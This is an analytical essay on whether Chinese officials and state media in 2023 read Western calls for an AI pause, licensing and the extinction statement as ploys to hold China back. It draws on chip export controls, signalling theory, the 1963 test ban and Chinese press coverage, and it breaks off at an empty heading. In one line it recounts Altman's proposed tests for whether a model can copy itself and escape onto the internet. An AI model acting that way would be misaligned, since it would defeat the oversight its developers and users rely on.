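# Chinese suspicion in 2023 that Western calls to pause AI were meant to hold China back

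## The 2023 warnings and where Chinese AI stood

In the spring of 2023, researchers and executives in North America and Europe made three public appeals for caution over artificial intelligence. An open letter in March asked laboratories to stop training their strongest systems for at least six months. In May the head of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, asked the US Senate to require licences for the most capable models. Two weeks later, a group of leading scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement ranking the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. American companies led the field at the time, and half a year earlier the US government had cut China off from the best chips. Some people in China may therefore have seen the appeals as a way to hold their country back. The question is who in China said so in 2023, in what words, and how often compared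 with people who objected for other reasons or agreed with the warnings.

Chinese suspicion matters because a pause among rivals depends on what each believes about the others. A laboratory that thinks the proposal is a trick will keep training, and its competitors, expecting this, have less reason to stop. A sincere call for a pause can therefore fail. Overestimating the suspicion is also harmful, because a Western government convinced that Beijing sees every safety proposal as a ploy may never make one.

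The same quarrel broke out openly in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an essay arguing for a slowdown across the industry. The essay also asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). In response, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (Castillo and Chan, 2026). Two days later, the state-run *Global Times* went further with *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), in which Chinese experts argued that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused to stop shared the goal of containing China.

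That accusation is explicit, but it is poor evidence about 2023. Amodei called for restraint and chip restrictions in the same essay, so his Chinese readers didn't have to guess at a connection. The 2023 open letter and the sentence about extinction do not name any country or propose export limits.

### What the three calls asked for

The first call was the pause letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit with staff in the United States and Europe that campaigns on large-scale risks from new technology. The letter is dated 22 March 2023, but most people first saw it a week later. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian AI scientist who founded Mila, signed it on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Stein-Perlman (2023) copied the text to an online forum early that morning in *FLI open letter*.

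The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) mainly called on all AI laboratories to immediately stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's newest model, released about two weeks earlier. The pause was to last at least six months, be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors". If the laboratories could not arrange it quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules for outside auditors to enforce, while policymakers set up regulators and began to track large concentrations of computing power. The letter expressly exempted other AI research.

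The letter set its threshold by a product, GPT-4, whose size OpenAI had not published. Two days after the letter became public, the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring the computation used in a training run instead, but gave no figure. The letter also left open which governments should act and whether any Chinese laboratory counted as a key actor. The FAQ described those affected as "a very small pool of actors who possess this capability". No Chinese company had shown the public anything stronger than GPT-4, so a pause would have first restricted a few Western firms.

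In the FAQ, the institute also reassured critics at home who feared that a pause would let other countries catch up, saying that six months was "not long enough for others to 'catch-up'". A wary reader in Beijing could have taken this as a promise that the American lead would survive the pause, but it would take Chinese texts drawing that conclusion to show that anyone did.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the second call on 16 May 2023 before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. According to the transcript in Hendrix (2023), *Transcript*, he opened by suggesting that the US government might combine licensing with testing for models above some level of capability. When Senator John Kennedy later asked each witness for two or three concrete reforms, Altman proposed a new agency that could grant and revoke licences, a set of safety tests (for instance, whether a model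 can copy itself and escape onto the internet), and audits by outside experts.

Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that a regulatory threshold based on computing power would be the easiest to write, but he preferred one based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create new biological agents. Smaller companies, open-source projects and individual researchers would face lighter rules.

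Senator Lindsey Graham suggested to Altman that no scheme would be right unless something was done about China, and Altman agreed that some controls with global effect were necessary. When Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of creating an agency, Altman began with "America has got to continue to lead." The first danger he named was that rules might slow American industry while China or another country moved faster. He had already told the committee that US leadership was critical to developing powerful AI with democratic values in mind.

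The third call, the extinction statement, appeared on 30 May. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the whole statement was one sentence, which said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It did not propose a pause, a law or an institution. The signatories included Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The press release also lists AI professors from Chinese universities among the notable signatories.

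The accusation that "the West" was trying to slow China therefore means something different for each call. The pause letter called for a halt that was meant, on paper, to cover everyone. Altman's licences would have bound developers under American law, but on their own would not have restricted a laboratory in Beijing. The extinction statement bound nobody. Altman's proposal was the least suited to holding China back, yet the hearing where he made it is where a suspicious reader would find the most quotable lines about keeping America ahead.

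### China's position that spring

Chinese readers of these texts had recently seen the United States set out to hold back Chinese technology. On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department announced new export controls. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes restrictions on China's ability to buy advanced computing chips, build and maintain supercomputers, and manufacture advanced chips. Sellers needed a licence to supply Chinese factories making chips beyond certain technical limits, and the department would normally refuse one if a Chinese company owned the factory. Americans also needed a licence to help certain Chinese plants develop or produce chips. The controls directly affected AI because training a large language model takes thousands of advanced processors running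 together.

The department cited military use and human rights, saying that China used such chips to build weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. The language of keeping a lead came from the White House. Three weeks earlier, in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (2022), President Biden's national security adviser said that Washington used to be content to stay "a couple of generations ahead" in key technologies, but that this was no longer enough. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible."

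The difference between the two policies matters a lot to AI companies. In August 2023 Boris Van, an analyst at Bernstein Research, told Gordon (2023), in *ChatGPT’s rise has China scrambling to catch up*, that Chinese AI firms could manage with chips two generations old but would run into trouble at ten. The old American policy roughly allowed for a two-generation gap, whereas under the new one the United States sought the widest gap it could get.

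Beijing replied within a day. The Independent quoted Mao Ning, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman, as saying that the United States was abusing export controls out of a need to "maintain its sci-tech hegemony". Later that month, the state magazine *Beijing Review* used the same idea in the headline of Lan (2022), *Say no to tech hegemony*. The phrase was therefore in use five months before the first pause letter was published.

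ChatGPT's release in November 2022 took China's technology companies by surprise. The surprise was worse because Chinese institutions had published more papers in AI journals in 2021 than those of any other country. OpenAI did not offer the chatbot in mainland China or Hong Kong, and the Chinese authorities blocked its website. Domestic firms hurried to offer alternatives (Gordon, 2023, *Beijing state media warns against ‘excessive hype’ around A.I*). Baidu, the search company, presented its Ernie Bot in mid-March in a recorded demonstration. SenseTime, an AI developer already under American sanctions, showed a chatbot on 10 April. The next day, the e-commerce group Alibaba announced plans to put its own into smart speakers and office software.

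Chinese companies announced products faster than they finished them. On the day of SenseTime's launch, the *Economic Daily*, a state-run newspaper, warned of "excessive hype" and signs of a bubble in technology shares. Users who compared Ernie Bot with ChatGPT posted unflattering results, and Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, publicly estimated how far behind China was. The letter calling for a pause at the level of GPT-4 thus reached China while its companies were still rushing to reach that level.

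The Chinese government was preparing its own restraints on AI. On 11 April, thirteen days after the pause letter became public, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or code. Under Article 6 of the draft, in the English version by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), *Translation*, a company would have to submit a security assessment to the regulator before offering such a system to the public. Under other articles, output would have to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and be true and accurate, providers would be responsible for the legality of their training data, and users would have to register under their real identities. If a system produced forbidden content, its provider would have three months to retrain it or otherwise keep the content from recurring.

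Zichen Wang, a commentator on Chinese policy, wrote that day that the draft "basically requires a license". In that sense, Beijing had proposed official permission for AI five weeks before Altman proposed it to the Senate. But Altman wanted a licence for models above a high threshold of capability, because he feared what future systems might do. The Chinese draft covered public chatbots of any strength and dealt largely with what they produced and whose data they used. It does not address a loss of human control over AI, and nothing in its text links it to the pause letter.

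The draft rules weaken the assumption that China wanted no limits on AI in 2023. On the day they were published, Meyer (2023), in *China’s strict new limits for generative A.I. chatbots*, pointed out that China was limiting its own companies even though Western opponents of the pause, including the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had said it would only benefit China. This evidence is somewhat weaker because the limits did not last in that form. The regulator took comments until 10 May, adopted a final version on 10 July and brought it into force on 15 August, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on administrative measures for generative artificial intelligence services*, and Gordon's August article describes several of the tougher provisions as weakened by then. Still, in drafting strict rules and then softening them, China was weighing control against speed, much as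 other governments were.

### Four kinds of response

Chip controls, a national race to catch up and new domestic rules gave Chinese commentators many reasons to criticize American AI policy or dislike the idea of a pause. Only some of those reasons involve distrust of the people who issued the warnings. The table therefore distinguishes four kinds of response, using invented examples.

| Kind of response | What it claims | Invented example |
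|---|---|---|
| Accusation of motive | The people calling for restraint intend to slow China or protect their own lead | "They want everyone to stop now because they are in front." |
| Objection from lag | China is behind and should not stop, whatever the callers intend | "We have not caught up yet, so this is no time for us to rest." |
| Objection on other grounds | A pause is unworkable, ineffective or unnecessary, with no reference to rivalry | "Nobody could check whether a laboratory had really stopped training." |
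| Complaint about US technology policy | American export controls or alliances are unfair or harmful, with no mention of warnings about AI risk | "Washington's chip ban is bullying and breaks the rules of trade." |

Only the accusation of motive counts as suspicion here. The other three are easy to mistake for it, especially in translation or in a short quotation. The best example is Mao Ning's remark in October 2022 that America acts to keep its hegemony. It was a complaint about US technology policy, made before the 2023 warnings. Without its date and the words "export control", it could pass for an accusation about the motive behind the warnings.

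The objection that China lagged behind is harder to distinguish from suspicion of the signatories' motives, because it also mentions rivalry and rejects the pause. But a person can think the signatories honest and still conclude that their proposal would be bad for China. Schmidt and the investor Marc Andreessen opposed a pause, arguing that it would help China close the gap, and they could believe this without thinking that Bengio or the Future of Life Institute was secretly trying to help China. Likewise, a Chinese executive who argued that a pause would keep China behind should not be assumed to doubt the signatories' honesty.

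Lumping the four together can make the suspicion look many times more common than it was. In another invented example, a search turns up ten critical Chinese articles: four say that China is behind, three say that a pause could not be enforced, two complain about chips and one alleges a plot. Someone who files all ten under "Chinese suspicion" will report ten cases instead of one. The error then spreads, because later writers tend to cite the total rather than the articles. A sample made up only of critics also leaves out Chinese people who agreed with the warnings, such as the professors who signed the extinction statement.

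Articles that discuss both the pause letter and the chip controls call for some judgement. A writer who describes the letter in one paragraph and attacks the controls in the next is making an accusation of motive only if they claim that the letter serves the same end as the controls. Readers may infer that connection even if the writer doesn't make it.

This test is strict and can undercount suspicion. People do not publish everything they suspect, especially where the state supervises the press, and an official who privately thought the pause letter was a trick may have left no record of it. A small number of written accusations would show that few people made the charge publicly, but not how many believed it.

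## How a call for restraint can serve the side that is ahead

A call for restraint can be sincere and still leave one side better off. A rule that stops everyone favours whoever is ahead when it takes effect. A rule that lets only proven developers continue favours the leaders even more, because they have the track record to qualify. A country in second place therefore has reason to be wary of such proposals even if it knows nothing about the people making them. But a rule that stops only the leader helps the follower. Whether the 2023 calls would have held China back depends on whom each would have stopped, and for how long.

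### A follower two years behind

Suppose a leading laboratory has just trained a model as capable as GPT-4, and a follower would need 24 months to match it. Both move at the same steady speed, so with no rule the follower stays 24 months behind. The 24-month gap is an invented figure, used here to compare rules.

The pause letter's main demand was that nobody train a model stronger than GPT-4 for six months. The leader would have to stop, while a follower well below that threshold could keep working. A follower that was two years behind when the pause began would be 18 months behind when it ended.

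A broader pause on all training of large models stops both laboratories. When they resume six months later, the gap is still 24 months. A follower has more reason to resent this version, and someone who had heard only that Western scientists wanted to "pause AI" could easily have thought they meant this one.

A lasting ceiling at GPT-4's level helps the follower most. The leader can go no higher, and after 24 months the follower draws level.

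The gap lasts when a rule treats the two laboratories differently. Suppose a licensing authority with power over both lets the leader go beyond GPT-4 but not the follower. The follower reaches GPT-4's level in 24 months and then has to stop, while the leader moves on. Or suppose the leader's government withholds advanced chips from the follower, which can then work only at half speed and falls another half-month behind every month.

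| Rule | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 24 months | 24 months |
| Six-month stop above GPT-4 only | 18 months | 18 months |
| Six-month stop to all large-model training | 24 months | 24 months |
| Lasting ceiling at GPT-4 for everyone | 18 months | None |
| Only the leader gets a licence to pass GPT-4 | 24 months | 36 months |
| No licences, but the follower lacks chips and works at half speed | 27 months | 42 months |

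A suspicious follower would object that the example ignores what the leader could do during the pause. The pause letter exempted other AI research, so the leader could spend the six months collecting data, testing cheaper methods on small models and planning its next large one. If that work later recovered four of the six lost months, the follower would end up 22 months behind instead of 18. If it recovered all six, the gap would return to 24 months.

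Followers also learn from what leaders publish and sell. A leader that releases nothing new for six months gives them less to copy. If this halved a follower's speed during the pause, the follower would gain three months on the leader instead of six.

Cheating matters more under the broad pause. If both laboratories promise to stop all training and the leader secretly continues, the gap grows from 24 months to 30. Under the narrower pause the follower never stops, so a leader that cheats keeps the lead it would have had without a pause.

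The steady speed is the least realistic assumption. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) raises the possibility that a small lead in AI compounds into a much larger one. AI systems already help to build their successors, so a laboratory with better systems may also improve them faster. If so, the table understates both the value of the six months that the follower gains from a narrow pause and the harm done by a rule that lets only the leader continue.

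None of these complications makes the pause letter a good way to hold China back. In the worst case for the follower, the leader makes up the lost time and the old gap returns. The suspicion fits licensing combined with export controls much better, since together they would have let approved American companies keep training while Chinese companies struggled to find the hardware.

A wary reader could still worry about what would follow the pause, because the letter also asked for safety rules and regulators that would have outlasted the six months. If the leading laboratories and their governments wrote those rules, a short pause that helped the side that was behind could have led to a permanent system that did not help it. The worry is fair, but it depends on later decisions that the letter left open.

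A policy can clearly preserve a lead without having been designed for that purpose. The Commerce Department issued the chip controls seven months before Altman proposed licences to the Senate. Someone could support both measures to keep China behind, but could also support licences out of fear of the technology, without having any view on chips.

### Cheap and costly signals

A reader in Beijing had to judge the motives behind the three calls mainly from words: an open letter, some testimony and a single sentence. Scholars of international relations use the term "cheap talk" for statements that people can make without giving anything up. A scientist afraid of AI would sign a letter asking for a pause, but so might a strategist who wanted China to stop advancing, and a reader could not tell their motives apart from the signatures alone.

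The other side can tell a sincere call for restraint from an insincere one if the caller does something that only a sincere caller would be likely to do. Yoder (2026) explains in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* that a signal is credible only if a dishonest sender would lose something by sending it, whether or not an honest sender would. The more a dishonest sender would lose, the more the other side can learn from the signal.

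An offer to allow inspections can be stronger evidence of sincerity than an open letter, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a Chinese official thinks the Americans proposing a pause are equally likely to be sincere or scheming. If 90% of sincere people and 90% of schemers would sign an open letter, the letter leaves the official's estimate of sincerity at 50%. Now suppose the Americans could offer to let Chinese inspectors into their data centres, and that 30% of sincere proposers would do so but only 3% of schemers. If they make the offer, the official should raise the estimate to about 91% (0.30 divided by 0.33). If they don't, the estimate should fall only to about 42%, because most sincere proposers would not have made the offer either.

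Such an offer is often missing. Yoder points out that gestures that would reassure a rival often leave the sender vulnerable, so even well-meaning states hold back. Hostile states can then pass as friendly more easily, since nobody expects more than a mild gesture. Threats are easier to make believable. A leader who publicly vows to fight for a territory loses support at home by backing down, and one who really means to fight loses nothing by making the vow. Voters are less likely to punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint towards an adversary.

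Arms control agreements have a similar weakness. Yoder argues that they reassure only if their terms favour the other side, because a hostile state would also sign an agreement that improved its own position. By this standard the pause letter made China a fairly good offer, since its threshold would have stopped the leaders and left those behind free to continue. But the Future of Life Institute had no power to stop anybody's training, and its FAQ had played down the gain to rivals. A leading laboratory that halted its training and let outsiders verify this would have given Beijing much better evidence.

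Yoder also writes that it can be hard to tell which issue motivates a friendly or unfriendly act. An American who supported a pause in 2023 might have feared AI, wanted to contain China or hoped to slow a commercial rival such as OpenAI. Observers abroad would have had trouble telling these motives apart, particularly if the American had more than one.

Patell and Guest apply the theory to a harder case, in which the United States promises not to use very powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They go through several ways of backing such a promise with a cost:

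- Under "tying hands", a government promises in public and suffers for breaking its word.
- A sunk cost is paid at once, whatever happens later.
- An installment cost falls due in the future, again whatever the government does.
- A reducible cost is paid up front, but the government can recover it by keeping the promise, as with assets held in escrow.

Sunk costs and installment costs work badly here, because an aggressive state would gladly accept them if they kept its rivals quiet until it had won. Patell and Guest think escrow is more promising, though it is untried and may be too small to matter compared with the value of dominance. In a pause, the leader might place a large store of chips in a neutral country and forfeit them if it resumed training early. None of the three calls of 2023 offered China anything like this.

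Patell and Guest also note that officials leave office and that people's aims can change once they have more power, so even a believable promise between governments in 2023 would have been a poor guide to what an American government would do in 2030. The letter's signatories, as private citizens, could offer even less assurance, and some Chinese readers may not have seen them as private. Patell and Guest quote research by Xiao (2025), who found that Chinese military researchers consistently treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing system AlphaGo, as an extension of American state power. That finding concerns technology rather than policy proposals, but someone who thought this way could easily have interpreted an American non-profit's letter in light of Washington's chip rules.

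### The same proposal from a different author

People often judge a proposal by who made it. Psychologists call one form of this reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal because an adversary made it. *Reactive Devaluation in Negotiation and Conflict Resolution* (Ross, 1995) describes a street survey that Ross, Constance Stillinger and others carried out in the United States during the Cold War. They asked passers-by about a plan for the two superpowers to halve their long-range nuclear weapons immediately and eliminate their nuclear arsenals over the following years. They told some people that the plan came from President Reagan, some that it came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and others that it came from a group of unnamed strategy analysts.

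When Reagan was the supposed author, 90% thought the plan favoured the United States or treated both sides evenly. The figure was 80% for the analysts and 44% for Gorbachev. Since the terms were identical, the name alone made the difference. Compared with the analysts as a neutral baseline, Reagan's name raised that share by 10 percentage points and Gorbachev's lowered it by 36.

In one of the three studies in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward and colleagues, 2002), Israeli Jews rated a real Israeli peace plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the Palestinians than when they attributed it to Israel's own government. In another, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs each rated a Palestinian plan lower when they believed it came from the other side.

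In the second study, Arab participants and Jewish hawks saw a proposal from the dovish Israeli government of the day as relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, while Jewish doves did not. The hawks were reacting against their own country's government, so a proposal can lose appeal even when its author isn't foreign. The effect also varies with politics inside each camp, so a Chinese nationalist and a Chinese computer scientist might have reacted to the pause letter quite differently.

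In their third study, Maoz and colleagues examined whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who wrote them. The pause letter could easily be read in different ways. For example, readers could take its demand that a pause be "verifiable" as a promise of fair treatment or as a plan to send foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

Suspicion of a rival's proposal is sometimes justified. When the value of a proposal is hard to judge, a rival's enthusiasm for it is a clue, because the rival may know something others do not. In March 2023 no outsider knew GPT-4's size or how soon OpenAI could train something better, so a Chinese executive might reasonably have wondered why some Americans were willing to stop at that point.

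These experiments make it easy to imagine Chinese readers receiving the letter coolly, but they don't test the stronger accusation that it had a secret purpose. Participants said only how good a plan was and whom it favoured. They were also American pedestrians and Israeli citizens responding to arms cuts and peace plans, so the studies can't show how large any such effect would be among Chinese readers of a letter about AI.

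### The test ban of 1963

Beijing had once before accused leading powers of using a safety measure to protect their lead, and that time it did so in an official statement. On 25 July 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union concluded the Partial Nuclear Test Ban Treaty in Moscow. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. All three countries already had nuclear weapons, while China was still developing its first.

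Six days later the Chinese government denounced the treaty as "a big fraud to fool the people of the world", as *Communist China's Attitude Towards Nuclear Tests* (1965) records. In August, Peking Radio called it an attempt "to bind China hand and foot" and accused Washington and Moscow of colluding to keep China from getting the bomb. The US State Department dismissed this as propaganda, according to NZPA-Reuter's *U.S. Rejects China's Collusion Charge*.

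China exploded its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The *Statement of the Government of the People's Republic of China* (1964), issued the same day, repeated the charge that the treaty had been meant to "consolidate the nuclear monopoly" of the three powers. This is a full accusation of motive, because it identifies who was responsible, what they wanted and whom they meant to hold back.

The reason given in the statement was that the United States had carried out several dozen underground tests over the previous year and used them to perfect its weapons. The treaty's rules were the same for everyone, but they favored countries with long experience of testing, which could carry on underground. A newcomer that signed would have had to make its first attempt there, which is technically harder. China also had a grievance against the Soviet Union, one of the three. By China's account, the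 Soviet Union had agreed in 1957 to help it with nuclear weapons technology and had broken the agreement in 1959.

A Chinese critic in 2023 who compared the pause letter to the nuclear test ban would have been drawing on real history, but the comparison suits a system of licences and chip controls better, because the letter would have stopped the leaders rather than the newcomer.

China replied in 1963 by asking for much more. According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction*, Beijing proposed that all countries destroy their nuclear weapons and, as an early step, end all tests, including those underground. By the standards of the signalling literature, this was also cheap talk, because China had no weapons to give up, though it tested one less than fifteen months later.

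The distrust outlasted China's first bomb. In its 1964 statement, China had promised never to use nuclear weapons first and asked the nuclear powers to agree not to use them against one another. In June 1966 the *People's Daily*, the party newspaper, reported that an American ambassador had asked, in connection with the test ban, whether China would consider a mutual agreement on no first use. The paper called the idea "a fraud" to draw China into the treaty, according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Limited Test Ban*. This looks like reactive devaluation, since China was rejecting something close to its own proposal. But the idea was also linked to a treaty China already opposed, which gave it another reason to refuse.

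Thirty years later China had changed its position. It joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, in 1992, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor. On 29 July 1996 it carried out a nuclear test and announced that it would stop testing from the next day. In the same statement, reproduced in the IAEA's *Communication of 1 August 1996 Received from the Permanent Mission* (1996), the government supported a complete ban on test explosions. China signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty that year, which Arnett, writing for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, called a watershed in Chinese arms control policy.

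China may have accepted the new treaty for one or both of two reasons. The treaty also banned underground tests, which removed the unequal treatment China had complained about in 1963. China had also caught up far enough to live with a ban. In its 1996 statement, it described its nuclear force as "capable and effective", and by then it had carried out 45 tests (Liang 2026, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The follower in the worked example likewise has less reason to fear a ceiling once it has reached that level.

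China also announced the halt to testing partly to convince other countries that it would sign the treaty on time, according to *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a Stanford University study. Giving up further tests before the treaty existed made the signal more credible, though a country that had just finished a test was giving up less.

China has moved from attacking test bans to defending them, but the change has limits. It has signed the comprehensive test ban treaty but not ratified it. In April 2026 the Vienna research centre VCDNP (2026) still counted China and the United States among six signatories that must ratify the treaty before it can enter into force. In February 2026 an American official accused China of a secret nuclear test in 2020. Liang reports that China's Foreign Ministry denied this, said Washington was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests, and urged the nuclear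 powers to renew their commitment to a moratorium. China was still accusing Washington of bad faith, but it was now doing so while supporting a halt to testing.

### Climate limits as a Western plot

A more recent precedent involves writers and broadcasters as well as officials. Between 2008 and 2011, several Chinese writers published books arguing that limits on carbon emissions were a Western weapon against China's rise. Annie Lab's *Narratives that drive climate misinformation in China* (2023), a report by fact-checkers at the University of Hong Kong, summarizes a study of these books by the sociologist John Chung-En Liu. The writers argued that a cap on emissions would hold back Chinese industry, and one of them, Deng Guangchi, added that poor countries would have to buy their clean technology from Europe.

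A similar suspicion about climate change had already reached a mass audience in China. In 2010 the economist Larry Lang devoted an episode of a popular evening television show to the "Climate Change Great Swindle". That year Gou Hongyang published *Low-Carbon Plot*, which claimed that Western governments and companies had invented man-made climate change to protect their way of life at poorer countries' expense. Government-approved bookshops stocked it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chop and change*. *Green Politics in China* describes other sceptics who accepted the science but saw the push for low-carbon societies as a form of Western dominance. Their position is close to that of someone who believes AI is dangerous but distrusts the Americans proposing a pause.

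Around 2012 the official view changed, and the books largely disappeared from Chinese media. Annie Lab connects the shift to a new belief that green technology was a business opportunity, and China later became one of the world's largest makers of it. As with nuclear testing, the suspicion faded from official policy as China's position improved, but it persisted online. *Intersecting nexus of politics and science* (Chen and Ni, 2026) examined 2,426 posts by climate sceptics on Zhihu, a large Chinese question-and-answer site, and identified "Western Conspiracy" as one of four types of argument. Because the sample included only sceptical posts, it can't show how common the idea is among Chinese internet users. In a Chinese survey from 2012, 93% of respondents said that climate change was happening, which suggests that the books did not reflect public opinion.

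People outside China have made this kind of accusation too. In November 2012 Donald Trump, then a businessman, wrote that the Chinese had created the idea of global warming to make American industry less competitive. He later called the remark a joke.

In both precedents, the Chinese accusers openly attributed hidden motives to the West. The government made the charge about nuclear weapons in formal statements, and approved bookshops sold books that made the one about carbon. Censorship did not prevent such accusations, at least while they suited official policy. If many people in China thought the same about the AI warnings of 2023, some of them should have been able to say so in print.

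## What Chinese state media and officials said

In 2023 at least six articles in the Chinese state press reported or commented on the pause letter or the extinction statement, and none claimed that the people behind the calls wanted to hold China back. Two supported a pause, and the other four reported the warnings or the dispute over them. State outlets are the obvious place to look for such an accusation because Beijing used them to attack the nuclear test ban in the 1960s.

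### Two endorsements in English

The first endorsement came on 3 April 2023, five days after most people first saw the pause letter. China Daily, the Communist Party's main English-language newspaper, published *Press pause to ensure AI benefits humanity* (2023) in its opinion pages without a byline. The writer called for "a suspension button" for giant AI systems and described this as "the only way for humanity to prevent high-tech systems from becoming uncontrollable", a stronger claim than any in the letter.

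The writer treated the letter as the latest step in a long effort to tie technology to human values. In 2017 more than 2,000 people had signed the Asilomar AI Principles, a list of 23 guidelines for AI research, and by the newspaper's count more than 100 similar documents had followed. The writer did not ask, as a suspicious one might have, why the letter came out just as Chinese companies were trying to catch up with GPT-4. The writer named two of the signatories, Elon Musk and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, without mentioning what country they worked in.

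The newspaper also reported, in a photo caption, that leading Chinese technology firms had come out against a pause the previous Thursday. It could have cited their opposition as a patriotic reason to reject the letter, but it backed the letter.

Gong (2023) reached a similar view in *Out-of-control AI Race Could Threaten Humanity*, a signed column published on 13 April in the *Science and Technology Daily*, the newspaper of China's science ministry. Gong acknowledged that some critics thought the letter dwelt too much on hypothetical and distant risks, and that the American technology site The Verge doubted it would have any effect, but countered that AI tools were already doing harm, such as spreading misinformation and helping students cheat. OpenAI had written that "at some point" the most advanced developers might need independent reviews and a limit on the growth of computing power,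 and Gong replied that the time had come.

Gong concluded that the letter "isn't perfect" but that its spirit "is correct". Gong did not explain the imperfections and mentioned only faults that Western critics had found. The column ended with an appeal for more attention to AI laws "before it's too late". China's internet regulator had published its draft rules on generative AI two days earlier, so it was a safe time to call for regulation.

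Both endorsements were in English. Chinese state outlets publish in English partly to present the country to foreigners, and concern about AI safety makes a good impression abroad. Articles in Chinese are therefore a better guide to what the state press told the Chinese public.

### What Chinese readers saw

The *Global Times*, a *People's Daily* group newspaper known for its nationalism, was a likely place for an accusation. On 8 April its Chinese edition ran a long feature by staff reporter Cao (2023) titled *一封联名公开信引爆科技圈!AI竞赛,踩刹车还是踩油门?* (roughly, "A joint open letter sets off the tech world! In the AI race, brake or accelerator?").

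Cao told *Global Times* readers that well-known Chinese scholars and industry figures had also signed the letter, and quoted two scholars who supported it. Duan Weiwen of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wanted a pause so that technology could develop at a pace people could control. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University thought the warning necessary and suggested learning from the nuclear non-proliferation agreement. His suggestion contrasted with Beijing's attitude to nuclear agreements in the 1960s, when it denounced the test ban as a fraud.

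The opponents in Cao's article raised practical objections and did not mention rivalry. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, called the proposal unrealistic and ineffective, and Bill Gates doubted that a pause would solve anything. The Chinese critic, Zou Rongjin, who runs an AI school at a university in Nanjing, compared limits on AI to inventing the car and then telling everyone to keep using horse-drawn carriages.

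Cao did distrust OpenAI. The article criticizes the American company for not disclosing its training data or methods, and repeats American users' complaints that ChatGPT refused to write a poem praising Donald Trump but readily praised Joe Biden. It also describes Samsung employees who had leaked company information by typing it into the chatbot. If anything, these criticisms support the letter, since Cao used them to explain why people had become worried about AI.

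A state outlet did report an accusation about the letter's motives that month, but it had nothing to do with China. On 2 April CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster, published *AI experts disown Musk-backed GPT pause campaign citing their research* (2023), based on a Reuters story. Four researchers had expressed concern after the letter cited their work. One of them, Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face, said the letter put forward a view of AI "that benefits the supporters of FLI", the Future of Life Institute. CGTN also reported that Max Tegmark, the institute's president, found the suggestion that Musk was trying to slow down his competitors "quite hilarious" and said Musk had played no part in drafting the letter.

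The doubts in the CGTN article about the motives behind the pause letter came from Western critics and concerned Musk's business interests and the institute's priorities. CGTN's editors did not add a Chinese angle, although Musk's supposed wish to slow his rivals gave them an obvious chance to do so. Someone counting articles could easily misclassify this one as Chinese state media questioning the letter's motives.

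On 12 May the *Wenhui Daily*, a party-controlled newspaper in Shanghai, gave a full page to the subject. In *对话曾毅* ("A conversation with Zeng Yi"), Shen (2023) asked the Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher why he had signed the letter. The page's main feature, also by Shen, covered Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google and his warning that AI might be a more urgent threat than climate change.

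Shen gave a commercial explanation for the reckless pace of AI. OpenAI knew the risks, Shen wrote, but was unwilling to stop or slow down much and expected society to prepare itself. Shen also wrote that ChatGPT had started a worldwide "arms race" in large models, which small companies had joined. Zhang Weiqiang of RealAI, a Chinese company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, said that competition helped the industry grow quickly but that the models' built-in safety weaknesses also needed attention. Shen was sympathetic to the pause letter, and thought the signatories feared that machines would take the meaning out of human life and damage human relationships more than they feared that machines would soon be cleverer than people.

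The feature presents China's own rules as a national achievement, so the newspaper had little reason to describe regulation as a foreign attempt to hold China back. Shen noted that China was moving at about the same speed as the European Union, and Liang Zheng explained how the draft published in April had put a "bridle" on generative AI. Liang also wanted stricter controls for high-risk uses than for ordinary office work or entertainment.

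### The Senate hearing and the extinction statement

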